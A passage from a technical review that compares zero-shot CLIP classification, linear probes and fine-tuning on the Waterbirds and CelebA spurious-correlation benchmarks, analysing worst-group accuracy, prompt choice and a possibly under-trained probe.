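| Dai and Joshi | ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 61.4 | +25.2 |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 | 65.9 | +40.2 |
| Dai and Joshi | ViT-L/14@336px | 35.7 | 72.3 | +36.6 |
| Petryk and colleagues | CLIP | 43.5 | 56.9 | +13.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 33.6 | 62.9 | +29.3 |
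| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 47.0 | 56.8 | +9.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 34.0 | 66.5 | +32.5 |

The zero-shot scores in the first two rows differ by only half a point, which suggests that both papers used much the same embeddings and the same evaluation groups. The probe scores differ by 53 points, so the problem was probably in training the probe.

### The prompt and the size of the gain

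Some of the gains in the table depend on the zero-shot prompt. Dai and Joshi tried four pairs of prompts on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. Worst-group accuracy was 24.9% with "landbird" and "waterbird", 34.6% with "terrestrial bird" and "aquatic bird", 35.7% with "a photo of a landbird" and its waterbird equivalent, and 45.6% with "This is a picture of a landbird." and its equivalent. Average accuracy stayed between 87% and 91% for all four pairs.

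No prompt in that list scores close to the 72.3% of their ViT probe. For ResNet-50, the highest zero-shot score with prompts that name only the class is 54.2%, from Zhu and colleagues. Zhang and Ré reached 55.9% with prompts that also name the background. Dai and Joshi's ResNet-50 probe beats these scores by 7.2 and 5.5 points, or about 2.6 and 2.0 standard errors if the probe's errors are independent of the zero-shot classifier's. The gains of 9.8 points for ViT-B/32 and 13.4 points for Petryk and colleagues are less certain, because a better prompt might erase them.

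### Training without counterexamples

A probe can also fall below zero-shot classification on Waterbirds because its training set lacks some of the groups in the test set, which is unrelated to the outlier. Petryk and colleagues also built Waterbirds-100%, a version whose training set has only 3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water. The validation and test sets still contain all four groups, in the same numbers as before.

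| Training set | Classifier | Worst group | Mean of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Zero-shot CLIP | 43.5 | 73.2 |
| 95% matching | Logistic regression on CLIP features | 56.9 | 80.6 |
| 100% matching | Logistic regression on CLIP features | 32.2 | 68.4 |
| 95% matching | ResNet-50 trained from ImageNet weights | 73.1 | 86.9 |
| 100% matching | ResNet-50 trained from ImageNet weights | 34.3 | 69.8 |

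Without counterexamples, the probe drops from 13 points above zero-shot classification to 11 points below it. The 11-point gap is about four standard errors, even if the worst group is one of the small ones. Zaazou and Thomas independently found the same reversal with other encoders.

The last two rows show that a full ResNet-50 with no CLIP training loses even more when the counterexamples are removed, so the loss isn't specific to CLIP or to linear classifiers. The ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy at 100% varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over ten runs.

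Petryk and colleagues then tested what such a network learns by keeping the Waterbirds-100% training set but relabelling the validation and test images by background instead of bird. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way scored 72.9% on its worst group, more than twice its worst-group accuracy on the bird task, so it had mostly learned to classify backgrounds. Steering the network towards the image regions that CLIP associates with "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird" raised worst-group accuracy on the bird task to 56.7%, with the prompts supplying information about the target that the labelled images lacked.

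Zhang and Ré's ResNet-50 probe scored 7.9% even though they trained it on the standard version, which includes 240 counterexamples (birds on the opposite background). Every probe trained without counterexamples in the two papers scored higher, from 19.6% to 32.2%. The encoders differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a probe trained with some counterexamples should do better than probes trained with none.

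### Same embeddings, same labels, higher scores

Several other classifiers did much better than 7.9% with ResNet-50 embeddings and the same imbalanced class labels. The adapter of Zhang and Ré scored 60.8%. Zhu and colleagues' adapter, which transforms the text embeddings as well as the image embeddings, scored 61.4%.

Zhang and Ré also tried a nearest-neighbour rule, which involves no training and so has no learning rate or stopping point. It gives each test image the class of the training image whose embedding is closest to its own by cosine similarity. Its accuracy was 39.9% on the worst group and 93.9% on average, both higher than the probe's.

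Adapters and nearest neighbours aren't linear classifiers, so they leave open the possibility that a straight boundary is too simple for this task. A result from Zhu and colleagues closes most of that gap. They tested prompt tuning, which replaces the words around the class name with 16 learned vectors and keeps both encoders fixed. The score of class *c* is

$$s_c(u)=\frac{\Phi(t_c)^{\top}u}{\tau}$$

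where $t_c$ is the learned prompt, $\Phi$ is the text encoder and $\tau$ is CLIP's temperature. Once training ends, $\Phi(t_c)$ is a fixed vector, so the result is a linear classifier on the image embedding, with no intercept. Trained on plain average loss with ResNet-50, it reached 61.7% on the worst group and 96.2% on average.

A linear probe could have learned the same weights as prompt tuning. Prompt tuning can only reach weights that the text encoder can produce, and this restriction may make it rely more on the bird. But its result and Dai and Joshi's probe rule out several explanations of the 7.9%, because they show that the ResNet-50 embedding contains the necessary information, that a linear classifier can use it, and that training on the imbalanced labels can find such a classifier.

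The missing intercept is unlikely to explain the gap either. CLIP's embeddings of natural images lie in a narrow cone, as Zaazou and Thomas note, so they all share a large common component. A probe can put weight on that component and get much the same effect as an intercept.

### The optimiser settings

Zhang and Ré trained their Waterbirds probes by SGD with momentum 0.9, in batches of 128, for at most 100 epochs. The training set has 4,795 images, so each epoch took 38 steps and the whole run at most 3,800. They tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the probes, they list a learning rate of 0.001 on all nine benchmarks. This was the highest rate they tried, so a still higher one might have worked better.

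The adapter used the same learning rate, momentum, batch size and number of epochs as the probe. But the adapter's scores are cosine similarities divided by a temperature of 0.01, which multiplies them by 100, so a small change in its weights changes its predictions a lot. The probe's scores are the products $W^{\top}u$ without this factor, so a learning rate that trains the adapter well may be too low to change the probe much.

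The settings and scores suggest that the ResNet-50 probe was under-trained, meaning that when training ended, its weights were still far from those that minimise the training loss. Neither Zhang and Ré nor Zhu and colleagues, who report the same 7.9%, mention this possibility.

### What a half-trained probe would do

Let *d* be the difference between the probe's two weight vectors, with a positive score $d^{\top}u$ meaning "waterbird". Write $y_i=1$ for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and $p_i$ for the probability the probe currently gives to "waterbird". One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on a batch *B* is

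$$d \leftarrow d + \frac{2\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}(y_i-p_i)\,u_i$$

Suppose the weights start at zero, so that every $p_i$ is one half. Landbirds are 76.8% of the training set. Averaged over all the images, the sum then works out as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(y_i-\tfrac12\right)u_i = -0.27\,\bar{u} + 0.18\,(\mu_W-\mu_L)$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the mean embedding of all training images, and $\mu_W$ and $\mu_L$ are the means for waterbirds and landbirds.

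The first term pushes nearly every image towards "landbird", because nearly all of them share the component $\bar{u}$. The second term separates the classes by bird and background together, because water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds. If bird and background contribute roughly additively to the embedding, the difference between the class means is the full bird difference plus 0.9 times the background difference.

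Both terms push a waterbird on land towards the "landbird" label. One comes from the land background, which is typical of landbirds, and the other from the shared component. For a landbird on water, the shared component offsets the misleading background. So an early probe should do worst on waterbirds on land, and it may also misclassify some waterbirds on water.

Further training corrects this slowly. As the probe fits the typical images, their factors $(y_i-p_i)$ shrink and the misclassified images make up more of the gradient. The 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training set, so many steps may pass before they shift the boundary.

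How many steps are enough depends on the length of the embeddings. Each step changes *d* in proportion to *u*, and the score multiplies *d* by *u* again, so doubling the length of every embedding has the same effect on the scores as quadrupling the learning rate. A rough calculation indicates how much that could matter. Momentum of 0.9 makes steps about ten times as effective in the long run, which gives a total training budget of

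$$3{,}800\times 2\times 0.001\times 10 = 76$$

In a direction where the embeddings have mean squared component $\lambda$, the remaining distance to the best weight shrinks near the start by a factor of about $e^{-76\lambda/4}$. For $\lambda=0.05$, the probe covers about 60% of the distance by the end, and less for smaller values. If the embeddings had length one, the values of $\lambda$ over all 1,024 directions would add up to one, so at most 20 directions could reach 0.05. If they had length ten, the values would add up to 100, so all 1,024 directions could reach 0.05. The hypothesis is therefore plausible if the embeddings are short, but weak if they are long.

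### Too many errors on typical birds

The probe's average accuracy is some evidence that it was under-trained. Zhang and Ré report an average of 93.5%, which must be weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, because a probe that misclassifies 92.1% of even the smallest test group can't have a plain test average above 89.8%. On the same weighted average, a rule that uses only the background scores higher than the probe, at 95.0%.

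The ResNet-50 probe is less accurate on average than a classifier that identified the background perfectly and used nothing else. The two groups with mismatched backgrounds make up 5.0% of the weight. Since no group's accuracy is below 7.9%, these two groups account for at most 4.6 of the 6.5 points of error. At least 1.9 points must come from birds on their usual background. A probe that had simply learned the background too well would classify those birds correctly.

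If the probe made no mistakes on landbirds, its accuracy on waterbirds on water would be about 75%. This pattern is expected from a half-trained probe that still predicts "landbird" too often, but confirming it would require each group's accuracy.

The other plain probes with a weighted average all score above 95.0%. Zhu and colleagues' three probes score from 95.6% to 96.5%, Zhang and Ré's own ViT-L/14 probe scores 97.6%, and Dai and Joshi's two score 96.6% and 97.8%. The probe that scores 96.6% uses ResNet-50, so the encoder doesn't prevent a better fit.

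### One epoch of Adam

Dai and Joshi's training schedule seems to be a serious objection to the idea that too little training produced the 7.9%. Their ResNet-50 probe reached 61.4% after a single epoch in batches of 256, which is 19 steps. With one two-hundredth of the steps used for the 7.9% probe, it might have been expected to do worse.

The optimisers differ, however. Dai and Joshi used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. Adam divides the update of each weight by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. Each weight can therefore move by about 0.01 per step whether its gradient is large or small, and the length of the embeddings hardly matters. Directions with weak gradients, which SGD learns last, also move much sooner. (The choice of Adam was their own: *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), whose choice of encoders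 they follow, used SGD and tuned its learning rate separately for plain training.)

Nineteen steps of Adam can thus train a probe further than thousands of small SGD steps. The objection still narrows the hypothesis, because making few passes over the data can't be the problem in itself, so the learning rate must have been too low for the scale of the ResNet-50 embeddings.

Dai and Joshi's probe may not have converged after 19 steps either, and more training could have raised or lowered its 61.4% worst-group accuracy. Their result shows that plain training can produce a good ResNet-50 probe, but not that training to convergence would.

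Two other results from Zhang and Ré are hard to reconcile with the under-training hypothesis. Their ViT-L/14 probe scored 65.9% with the same listed settings as the probe that scored 7.9%. Under-training can explain this difference only if the ViT-L/14 embeddings are longer or separate the birds more easily. Their linear probes trained on ResNet-50 embeddings scored 51.3% and 63.9% after the data was balanced by guessed group, so a low learning rate could produce a score as low as 7.9% only in combination with the rarity of waterbirds on land.

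### How to settle it

The most direct test would be to fit a logistic regression to convergence on the same ResNet-50 embeddings. With 4,795 rows and 1,024 columns, the data are small enough for an ordinary computer. The fit would need to be repeated with several strengths of weight penalty, because without a penalty, the loss has no minimum and the weights grow without limit if a flat boundary can separate the training classes perfectly. Fitting with and without an intercept, and with raw and normalised embeddings, would test the other peculiarities of the 2022 probe with little extra computation.

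Petryk and colleagues' logistic regression is the closest thing to this test so far, and its score of 56.9% supports the under-training explanation. They released their code, so it should be possible to check which encoder and solver they used. Zhang and Ré don't appear to have released theirs, and no later paper seems to have investigated the 7.9% result.

A second run should repeat the 2022 settings exactly, record the accuracy of all four groups after each epoch, and then continue with learning rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If under-training caused the low score, the probe should score near 8% at a learning rate of 0.001 and improve with more steps or a higher rate. If the repeated run scored around 60% from the start, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the original experiment or its tables. Such a mistake is plausible because the paper gives two different zero-shot scores for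 ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and the two balanced probes' scores, 51.3% and 63.9%, are swapped between the main text and the appendix.

The hypothesis would fail if the converged probe also scored near 8%. In that case, minimising average loss on these embeddings would itself lead to low accuracy on waterbirds on land, and Dai and Joshi's 61.4% would be due to stopping after 19 steps.

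## CelebA hair colour: a drop that depends on the zero-shot baseline

On CelebA, linear probes from three papers all have low worst-group accuracy, but the reported zero-shot worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 ranges from 27.0% to 72.8%. The same probe can look far worse than zero-shot classification or slightly better, depending on which baseline is used.

### The probe scores

Zhang and Ré's 2022 probes scored 11.9% on the worst group with ResNet-50 and 28.3% with ViT-L/14. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) got similar results in *FairerCLIP*, which proposes a way to remove information about gender or background from CLIP's embeddings. They trained ordinary probes as baselines, following Zhang and Ré's settings, and these scored 13.1% and 30.4%, with spreads of 0.9 and 1.5 points. The small differences show that they reran the experiment, whereas the row in Zhu and colleagues' table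 is identical to Zhang and Ré's.

Dai and Joshi trained for a single epoch and got higher scores, 38.9% and 47.2%.

Other ways of minimising average loss on the same class labels give similar results. Zhu and colleagues tried prompt tuning and adapters. In *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, You, Min and colleagues (2024) trained only the projection layer at the end of CLIP's image encoder, which is similar to training a linear probe. They used the version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

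| Study | What was trained | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | Linear probe | 11.9 / 94.7 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | Linear probe | 13.1 / 94.8 | 30.4 / 94.6 |
| Dai and Joshi | Linear probe | 38.9 / 95.3 | 47.2 / 94.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Prompt tuning | 35.0 / 94.8 | 26.7 / 94.6 |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | Adapter | 41.9 / 94.7 | 40.0 / 94.3 |
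| Zhu and colleagues | Adapter | 60.6 / 94.4 | 54.4 / 94.5 |
| You and colleagues | Projection layer | 52.8 / 93.9 | 23.3 / 94.3 |

Average accuracies all lie within 1.5 points of each other, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 11.9% to 60.6%. Training details clearly affect worst-group accuracy, which varies by 27 points, or about six standard errors, even among the plain ResNet-50 probes.

Too few training steps are less likely to explain the low scores here than on Waterbirds. Zhang and Ré trained their CelebA probes for up to 50 epochs in batches of 128, which is about 63,600 steps, compared with 3,800 on Waterbirds. Dai and Joshi's probe had far less training and did better on the worst group.

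On Waterbirds, Dehdashtian and colleagues' ResNet-50 probe scored 13.2% on the worst group, against 39.6% for zero-shot classification, while their ViT-L/14 probe scored 65.4%. These results bring the number of plain Waterbirds probes to thirteen, and Zhang and Ré's 7.9% is no longer the only one below zero-shot. A mistake in the 2022 tables is now an unlikely explanation for the 7.9%. Under-training is still a good candidate, because the new ResNet-50 probe followed the earlier settings and its average accuracy of 94.6% is again below the 95.0% that the background alone would give.

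### The probes fail on blond men

The probes' average accuracy shows that their worst group is blond men. An average of 94.7% means an error of 5.3 points. Blond women are 14% of the training images, so a probe that misclassified 88% of them would lose more than 12 points on them alone, and the two groups without blond hair are larger still. Only blond men are rare enough for a probe to misclassify 88% of them and still average 94.7%. The same reasoning applies to all six linear probes in the table.

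The scores are also consistent with the size of the group. The test set has 180 blond men, so each one changes the group's accuracy by about 0.56 points. Dai and Joshi's unrounded scores, 38.89% and 47.22%, correspond to 70 and 85 correct classifications out of 180.

Hair colour as such isn't the difficulty. Dai and Joshi also trained plain probes to recognise other hair colours, and accuracy on the minority group was 88.2% for black hair and 76.8% for brown hair.

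### The zero-shot scores and their prompts

For CelebA, Zhang and Ré give "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair." as an example prompt, but they don't list the prompt for the other class. Zhu and colleagues use "a photo of a celebrity with {class}", with "blond hair" and "non-blond hair" as the class names. The blond prompts are nearly identical, so the difference in the two papers' scores probably comes mostly from the wording of the non-blond prompt.

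Both papers also tried prompts that mention gender. Zhu and colleagues used "a photo of a celebrity, a {group} with {class}", where the group is "man" or "woman".

| Study | Prompts | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | Hair colour | 74.0 / 81.9 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| Zhang and Ré | Hair colour and gender | 70.8 / 82.6 | 72.4 / 81.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Hair colour | 55.0 / 88.0 | 27.0 / 85.9 |
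| Zhu and colleagues | Hair colour and gender | 53.4 / 73.5 | 66.9 / 83.1 |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | Zero-shot baseline | 75.9 / 82.3 | 72.8 / 87.6 |

Two other methods change only the prompts or their embeddings. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2024) add keywords describing a classifier's typical mistakes to the prompts, and Zhu and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 80.0% for this method with ResNet-50. The other method removes the directions associated with the spurious attribute from the text embeddings. Zhu and colleagues and Dehdashtian and colleagues both give its scores as 82.2% with ResNet-50 and 76.1% with ViT-L/14.

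### Zero-shot classifiers fail on other groups

Zhang and Ré's zero-shot classifiers make most of their errors on people who aren't blond. With ResNet-50, no group has an error rate above 26.0%, and blond people make up 14.9% of the training data, so they can account for at most 3.9 of the 18.1 percentage points of error. At least 78% of the errors must therefore be non-blond people labelled blond. The share is about 80% with ViT-L/14, which labels at least a quarter of non-blond people blond.

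Their worst group can't be the 180 blond men, because no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives either score. A score of 74.0% falls between 133 and 134 correct, and 62.1% falls between 111 and 112. The worst group is most likely women without blond hair, though the published figures don't rule out men without blond hair or blond women.

Zhu and colleagues' classifier for ViT-L/14 errs in the opposite direction. Its worst group must be blond women. The worst-group accuracy of 27.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number of blond men either, and if a non-blond group were the worst, average accuracy would be at most 70%, not the reported 85.9%. The classifier misses nearly three quarters of blond women, and its average accuracy is less than a percentage point above what it would get by always answering "not blond".

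With ResNet-50, the worst group for Zhu and colleagues' classifier must also be blond, but it could be men or women. The score of 55.0% is exactly 99 out of 180, which suggests but does not prove that the group is blond men.

On CelebA, Zhang and Ré's probe labels too many blond men as not blond, and their zero-shot classifier labels too many people as blond, so mixing the two sets of weights worked better than using either alone.

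### When the sign flips

The next table shows each linear-probe score minus each zero-shot score for the same type of encoder. A negative number means that the probe has lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification. The columns use the zero-shot scores from the prompts for hair colour alone in the first two papers and from the baseline in the third.

| Encoder | Probe score | Minus Zhu and colleagues | Minus Zhang and Ré | Minus Dehdashtian and colleagues |
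|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.9 | −43.1 | −62.1 | −64.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.1 | −41.9 | −60.9 | −62.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.9 | −16.1 | −35.1 | −37.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.3 | +1.3 | −33.8 | −44.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 30.4 | +3.4 | −31.7 | −42.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.2 | +20.2 | −14.9 | −25.6 |

With ResNet-50, the probe has lower worst-group accuracy than the zero-shot classifier in every pairing. The smallest gap, 16.1 points, is about three standard errors even if blond men are the worst group for both classifiers and the errors are independent. With ViT-L/14, all three probes do better than Zhu and colleagues' zero-shot classifier but much worse than the other two.

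The 1.3-point gain is a poor guide to the probe's effect on accuracy for blond men, because it compares the probe's accuracy on blond men with the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on blond women. Blond women are the zero-shot classifier's worst group, at 27.0%, so its accuracy on blond men must be higher, which means at least 49 correct out of 180. Zhang and Ré's probe gets about 51 right. The probe therefore gains at most about one point on blond men, and it may lose many points.

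Zero-shot accuracy on blond men is at least as high as zero-shot worst-group accuracy, and for the probe the two are equal. Accuracy on blond men therefore falls by at least as much as worst-group accuracy does. In Zhang and Ré's own comparison, it falls by at least 62.1 points with ResNet-50 and 33.8 with ViT-L/14.

On blond women, by contrast, Zhang and Ré's ViT-L/14 probe must be right at least about 60% of the time, because it makes so few errors overall. Zhu and colleagues' zero-shot classifier is right 27.0% of the time. Replacing that classifier with the probe would greatly improve accuracy on blond women, but nobody has published the figure needed to determine whether it would reduce accuracy on blond men.

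### How a prompt moves the boundary

Let $\hat{v}_b$ and $\hat{v}_n$ be the embeddings of the prompts for blond and not blond, and let $d=\hat{v}_b-\hat{v}_n$. The zero-shot classifier labels an image blond when $d^{\top}\hat{u}$ is positive. Write the image's embedding as $\hat{u}=m+r$, where *m* is the mean over all images and *r* is what distinguishes this one. Then

$$d^{\top}\hat{u}=d^{\top}m+d^{\top}r$$

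The term $d^{\top}m$ is the same for every portrait, so it biases the classifier toward one answer. CLIP's training doesn't calibrate this bias for a particular pair of prompts. Since CLIP's image embeddings share a large common component, a small change of wording can change the bias a lot. "Non-blond hair" also contains the words "blond hair", which may make the two text embeddings so close that incidental differences determine where the boundary falls.

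A simple model shows how much the position of the boundary can affect accuracy. Suppose scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for blond people and on −1 for everyone else. The classifier labels a person "blond" if their score is above some threshold, and 14.9% of people are blond. If we ignore gender, accuracy in per cent is as follows.

| Threshold | Blond | Not blond | Worst class | Average |
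|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93.3 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.87 | 55.2 | 96.9 | 55.2 | 90.7 |

Only the threshold differs between the three rows, so the score separates the two classes equally well in all of them. Average accuracy is highest in the last row because most people aren't blond, and a classifier that rarely predicts blond is seldom wrong about them. Accuracy on the worst class is highest in the middle row, where the error rates for the two classes are about equal.

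The published ResNet-50 results look like the lower two rows. Zhang and Ré's classifier reaches 74.0% accuracy on the worst group and 81.9% on average, while Zhu and colleagues' reaches 55.0% and 88.0%. With ViT-L/14, Zhang and Ré's classifier resembles the top row, since it labels too many people blond and is low on both measures. Dehdashtian and colleagues report higher scores on both measures for that encoder, which is consistent with a different prompt having moved the boundary back towards the balance point.

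Adding gender to Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-50 prompts seems to move the boundary past that point. Worst-group accuracy changes little, from 55.0% to 53.4%, but average accuracy falls from 88.0% to 73.5%. Classifiers with similar worst-group accuracy can have opposite faults. Here, the one without gender in its prompts does worst on a blond group, while the one with gender makes at least 73% of its errors on people who aren't blond.

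Real prompts also change the direction *d*, which affects how well the score separates the classes, so the model can't account for every difference. But it does show that two zero-shot scores can differ by 30 points even when neither prompt describes blond hair much better than the other.

### Choosing the prompt by its worst group

Zhang and Ré chose their prompt by worst-group accuracy on the validation images, which makes their zero-shot baseline hard to beat. On CelebA, this method favours prompts that balance errors on blond and non-blond people, even if average accuracy suffers. Their ViT-L/14 classifier averages 71.9% accuracy, which is lower than a rule that never answers "blond" would score.

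They selected the probe the same way, from many more candidates, but the extra candidates help little if training has biased all of them towards "not blond". A fairer comparison would also shift the probe's boundary by a constant chosen on the validation images. Any remaining difference would then be better evidence of how the direction learned from text compares with the one learned from labelled examples.

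There is a good case for giving the tuned baseline full weight. People who use CLIP tune prompts, and Radford and colleagues recommended it from the start. Trying another sentence takes almost no effort, and there is no special reason to think the default wording is the right one. Anyone who checked Zhu and colleagues' ViT-L/14 classifier on a few dozen blond women would notice that it missed most of them, and would try something else. Adding "man" and "woman" to the prompts raises its worst-group accuracy from 27.0% to 66.9%, above every probe in the table.

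This argument is persuasive for ViT-L/14. There are six zero-shot scores, counting the prompts with gender and the method that edits text embeddings. Five of them lie between 62.1% and 76.1%, while the best probe scores 47.2%. The sixth comes from a classifier that few people would knowingly deploy. Zhang and Ré's 62.1% is the lowest of the five, so it was not an unusually high baseline for this encoder, despite the way they chose it.

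### Which baseline fits which decision

Someone with a validation set that records both hair colour and gender can use it to tune both the prompt and the probe. The comparisons by Zhang and Ré and by Dehdashtian and colleagues fit this situation best, and they find that the plain probe's worst-group accuracy is 34 to 63 points lower than zero-shot. But group labels also allow other methods, including probes that correct for the imbalance, so a plain probe would be an odd choice for someone who had these labels and cared about accuracy on blond men.

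When group labels are unavailable, the relevant comparison is between an untuned prompt and a probe chosen without group information. No paper here reports exactly that comparison for CelebA. The closest available comparison is between Zhu and colleagues' fixed prompt and Dai and Joshi's one-epoch probe. The probe's worst-group accuracy is 16 points lower than the prompt's with ResNet-50 and 20 points higher with ViT-L/14. Because the figures come from different papers and possibly different versions of ViT-L/14, the only general advice they support is to check some images of blond men by hand.

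A team that already runs a zero-shot classifier should use it, with its existing prompt, as the baseline and compare all four groups separately, because a single worst-group score could rise while accuracy on blond men fell. Total errors matter too. Zhang and Ré's ViT-L/14 zero-shot classifier makes about 28 errors per hundred people and their probe makes about five, so a user who mainly wants correct hair colours would reasonably prefer the probe even though it is less accurate on blond men.

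Some attributes may have no usable zero-shot prompt. Dehdashtian and colleagues also classified CelebA portraits by whether the person has high cheekbones. With ResNet-50, zero-shot classification was right 50.5% of the time and a probe 84.8%. Among people with high cheekbones, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified the attribute was 5.8 points for zero-shot classification and 19.0 points for the probe. The smaller zero-shot gap is little advantage, though, because about half of the zero-shot predictions are wrong.

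## Full fine-tuning of CLIP and the accuracy of the worst group

Full fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights along with the classifier, so it can fit the training data far more flexibly than a probe can. This flexibility could help or hurt a rare group. Full fine-tuning can also damage the embedding that CLIP learned in pre-training, while a probe leaves it unchanged. Comparing the two methods on the same encoder therefore helps explain a drop in worst-group accuracy. If the probe also falls below zero-shot classification, damage to the embedding can't be the whole explanation.

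Such comparisons are rare, partly because researchers often use the word "fine-tuning" for methods that leave most or all of the encoder frozen. *Cross-Modality Debiasing* (Pang, Hoang and Zhou, 2024) uses it for training an adapter on CLIP's frozen embeddings. Trained with plain average loss, the adapter reached 44.2% worst-group accuracy and 95.3% average accuracy on CelebA, similar to the adapters and probes in other papers.

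### Training only the projection layers

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained only the projection layers, which map the encoders' outputs into the space that images and text share. They write that in preliminary experiments, freezing the encoders gave better average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset. This is weak evidence that full fine-tuning does worse, since the main text gives no figures for it.

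*Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) lists 786,432 trained weights for its ViT-L/14@336px and 14,789,632 for its ResNet-50. The ViT figure is the size of a single 1,024 by 768 matrix, so the result is still a linear classifier on frozen features. The ResNet-50 figure matches CLIP's attention-pooling layer, which sets how much each region of the image contributes to the embedding. Training that layer changes more of the model than a probe can, but leaves most of the network unchanged.

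The table gives their results on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, in per cent.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14@336px |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 44.9 / 90.8 | 34.0 / 88.5 |
| Plain classification loss | 54.4 / 93.5 | 58.1 / 96.8 |
| CLIP's contrastive loss | 77.1 / 81.3 | 89.7 / 97.2 |

Plain training raised worst-group accuracy by 9.5 points with ResNet-50 and 24.1 with the ViT, both more than four standard errors. The zero-shot accuracies that Yang and colleagues report for all four groups suggest why the ViT gained more. Its zero-shot classifier was right on 99.3% of landbirds on land and 90.2% of landbirds on water, but on only 34.0% of waterbirds on land and 55.6% of waterbirds on water. It tended to predict "landbird" whatever the background, and labelled examples can easily correct that kind of bias. The ResNet-50 zero-shot classifier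 instead did well on the two groups whose backgrounds matched the bird and badly on the other two.

For the last row of the table, they paired each training image with sentences containing its class name and minimised CLIP's original loss. They used the same class labels as in plain training and again trained only the projection layers, but worst-group accuracy was 23 points higher than with plain training for ResNet-50 and 32 points higher for the ViT. The choice of loss therefore matters a great deal even when most of the network is frozen. With ResNet-50, however, average accuracy fell 9.5 points below zero-shot.

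Higher accuracy didn't always come with more focus on the bird. Yang and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction and scored how well the maps overlapped with a box around the bird. For the worst group with ResNet-50, plain training raised accuracy but lowered this score from 0.479 to 0.139. With the ViT, the score rose from 0.551 to 0.680. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such heat maps are an imperfect guide to what a network uses.

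### Baby pacifiers and the missing benchmark

Yang and colleagues also searched ImageNet for unlabelled spurious attributes. They ran an object detector over the images and compared CLIP's accuracy on each class with and without each detected object. One of the largest gaps was for baby pacifiers. CLIP's ResNet-50 recognised them well when a baby was present, but often classified them as "water bottle" when there was no baby.

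They then trained the projection layers on images from those two classes. Plain training raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2% and average accuracy from 73.7% to 94.9%. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, and the two worst-group scores are consistent with 8 and 25 correct out of 26 images. After training, the worst-group score is higher than the average, which is possible only if the groups leave out some test images, presumably those of water bottles.

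A gain of 65 points is too large to be chance, even on so few photographs. But Yang and colleagues picked this class because zero-shot classification failed on it, so training had little accuracy to lose and a lot to gain. They left out CelebA because CLIP's accuracy didn't fall for blond men. Training could do harm there, because this rare group starts from a good zero-shot score. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether training can push a group's accuracy below its zero-shot level.

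Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) included CelebA in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, but they trained a linear head on fixed CLIP features, so their plain baseline is another linear probe. On Waterbirds, the probe's worst-group accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 59.4% for zero-shot classification. On CelebA, the probe had lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification (54.8% compared with 77.7%) but higher average accuracy (95.0% compared with 81.1%). The drop in worst-group accuracy on CelebA is more than four standard errors, and it occurred with no change to the encoder.

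The frozen features could support a much better classifier. Setlur and colleagues also trained a linear head with group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy reached 93.2% on Waterbirds and 90.8% on CelebA. Group DRO needs group labels, but CLIP's predictions can be good substitutes because CLIP identifies the spurious attribute far more reliably than the class. On Waterbirds, it identified the background correctly in 96.3% of images overall and in at least 90.6% of images in every group. When these predictions replaced the recorded labels, worst-group accuracy was still 91.1% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA.

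### Zero-shot, probe and full fine-tuning on one encoder

Zaazou and Thomas report results for all three methods on the same encoders. For fine-tuning, they used linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains a probe first and then updates the whole encoder from that starting point. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | LP-FT |
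|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| Waterbirds, 95% | SigLIP 2 | 50.9 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| COCO gender, 95% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 54.2 |
| COCO gender, 95% | SigLIP 2 | 64.2 | 32.3 | 41.2 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | SigLIP 2 | 50.9 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| COCO gender, 100% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
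| COCO gender, 100% | SigLIP 2 | 64.2 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

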